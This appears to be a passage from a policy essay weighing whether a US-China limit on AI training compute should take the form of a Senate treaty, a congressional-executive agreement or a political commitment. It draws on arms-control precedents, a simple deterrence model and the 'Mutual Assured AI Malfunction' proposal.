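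The theory assumes that the president chooses the form, but in arms control this has often been untrue. Swaine argues that senators, not the Soviet government, forced the change from a joint resolution for SALT I's Interim Agreement to a treaty for SALT II. For the Moscow Treaty, the George W. Bush administration first proposed parallel non-binding pledges. Russia insisted on a binding agreement, but the demand for a treaty again came from American senators. A president who goes to the Senate under pressure reveals less about his own intentions. Beijing would still learn from the vote how many senators accepted a compute cap, though their support could change later.

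Foreign governments have seldom demanded a Senate vote. The one clear case Swaine gives is the Philippines, which wanted both countries' senates to approve a new agreement on American military bases. The United States resisted submitting the agreement to its own Senate, and the Philippine Senate then rejected it.

### Approval by both houses

Hathaway (2008), in *Treaties' End*, argues that an agreement approved by both houses is probably easier to enforce than an Article II treaty, and likely to last longer. A treaty often needs a separate law to put it into effect, and Congress may never pass one, whereas a single statute can both approve an agreement and put it into effect. That statute also survives if the president withdraws from the agreement, while withdrawing from a treaty ends whatever force it had in American law. In *Creating Strong International Commitments* (Opinio Juris, 2008),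 Hathaway adds that senators would gain from this, because a president would have to return to them before undoing the results.

Yoo (2011), in *Rational Treaties*, accepts part of both arguments. He thinks treaties send a stronger signal beforehand, because winning two-thirds of the Senate is harder than winning a majority in each house. But he thinks congressional-executive agreements give a stronger guarantee afterwards, because a statute is harder to end than a treaty.

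For a compute cap, that guarantee might not last long. If a president withdrew and the statute stayed in force, American companies would remain under a limit that China no longer had to observe. Congress would almost certainly prevent this by writing that the limit ends with the agreement. China would then again be relying on the president not to withdraw. Hathaway's argument also works best for agreements that Congress approves after negotiation, and these are rare.

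### Why governments choose informal deals

In a 1991 article, the political scientist Charles Lipson explained why informal agreements appeal to governments. Governments can reach them quickly and quietly, without a visible national pledge or a ratification fight, and either side can change or drop them later. His best example of an important one is the 1962 deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and President Kennedy publicly promised not to invade the island. He also privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which were gone by the following April.

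A treaty could not have done this, because Kennedy needed an answer within days and did not want to be seen trading away an ally's missiles. But the secrecy that helped him would hinder a limit on AI training, because a government has to tell private developers what they may not do, while Kennedy could order the air force to remove missiles without explaining why.

Informal agreements have become more common and more important. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, describe the Article II treaty as "dying a slow death" and find that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow executive agreements too. Many of the most consequential American agreements of recent years have been wholly or largely non-binding. No central office tracked non-binding agreements before the 2022 reporting law, and Bradley and colleagues think the law only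 partly fixes this. Hollis's count of 88 non-binding instruments up to March 2025 is therefore best read as a minimum.

Without a full list of political commitments, nobody can repeat Nyarko's comparison for them. Governments that want a promise to last still have reasons to make it binding. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements* mentions the use of domestic courts, as well as the reputational damage and reciprocal penalties that may follow a breach even when no court can act.

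### Separating form from content

When comparing legal forms, it is easy to mistake the effects of something else for effects of the form. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2017) separates whether an agreement is binding, how much it requires governments to change, and whether it sets up any review of their conduct. The table applies these distinctions to five agreements.

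| Agreement | Legal form | Change required | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Article II treaty | Small; both sides already planned cuts | No inspections of its own |
| New START, 2010 | Article II treaty | Moderate | Data exchange and up to 18 inspections a year |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Executive agreement | No binding limit on emissions | Reports and expert review |
| Nuclear pledges, 1991 | Political commitment | Large for short-range weapons | None |
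| Iran deal, 2015 | Political commitment | Large for Iran | Continuous monitoring |

The least demanding nuclear agreement in the table is a treaty, and the one with the closest monitoring is a political commitment. Such differences in what agreements require also complicate studies of duration. Koremenos notes that the United States may accept an open-ended treaty because it is vague or requires little, as with many human rights treaties. Such treaties can stay in force indefinitely because nobody gains much by leaving, and they raise the average duration for treaties.

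### Monitoring and retaliation

Many scholars of international relations doubt that legal form has much effect on whether rivals comply with an agreement. On this view, each side keeps to a limit because it expects that if it cheats, it will be caught and the other side will respond in kind. Koremenos makes the narrower point that monitoring lets governments respond to a breach with one of their own, even if the agreement provides no punishment.

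A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose each side gains *c* a month while both keep the limit, *t* while it cheats undetected, and *p* once both have dropped the limit, where *t* is the largest and *p* the smallest. The other side detects cheating after *T* months and then drops the limit for good. If each side values a gain next month at a fraction *d* of the same gain now, keeping the limit pays as long as

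d^T ≥ (t − c) / (t − p)

With gains of 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for cheating and 1 for an open race, the right-hand side is one third. If *d* is 0.9, the limit holds as long as each side can detect cheating within ten months. Legal form is not in the formula, but it could still matter indirectly. For example, breaking a treaty might hurt a government's relations with its allies more than breaking an executive agreement would, which would make cheating less attractive.

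The model assumes that both sides return to an equal race after the cheating is discovered, which is doubtful for AI because a cheater might keep much of its lead. If it then gained 2 a month instead of 1, the other side would have to detect the cheating within six months to deter it. If it expected to gain at least the 3 a month it had gained under the limit, the threat of an open race would not deter it, however quickly the other side detected the cheating.

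*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, relies on a harsher threat. They argue that no major power would let a rival gain a decisive lead in AI, and that each could sabotage the other's projects. Sabotage could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, extend to bombing data centres. Each side would hold back because it expected a bid for dominance to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe something like it already exists. To keep it stable, they suggest that governments make known how they would probably retaliate and build data centres away from cities.

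If they are right, the Senate vote matters much less, because sabotage does not depend on a treaty. Sabotage also removes the cheater's lead, while merely resuming the race would not.

The main reply is that a government would not know when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Nuclear retaliation follows a visible attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and no obvious event separates an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance. A government that strikes early might start a war over a commercial product. If it waits, the rival could gain its lead through a better training method, without building a new data centre that others might notice. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning, since the engineers whose training run fails may blame a software fault.

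So far there is no public sign that either country has slowed its AI development for fear of sabotage. Supporters of deterrence could still argue that uncertainty makes governments cautious, because a state that does not know what would provoke a response will stop well short of anything that might. The threat would be clearer if both governments had agreed which training runs would provoke a response and what each could inspect. Deterrence therefore seems to need an agreement too, though a political commitment might be enough.
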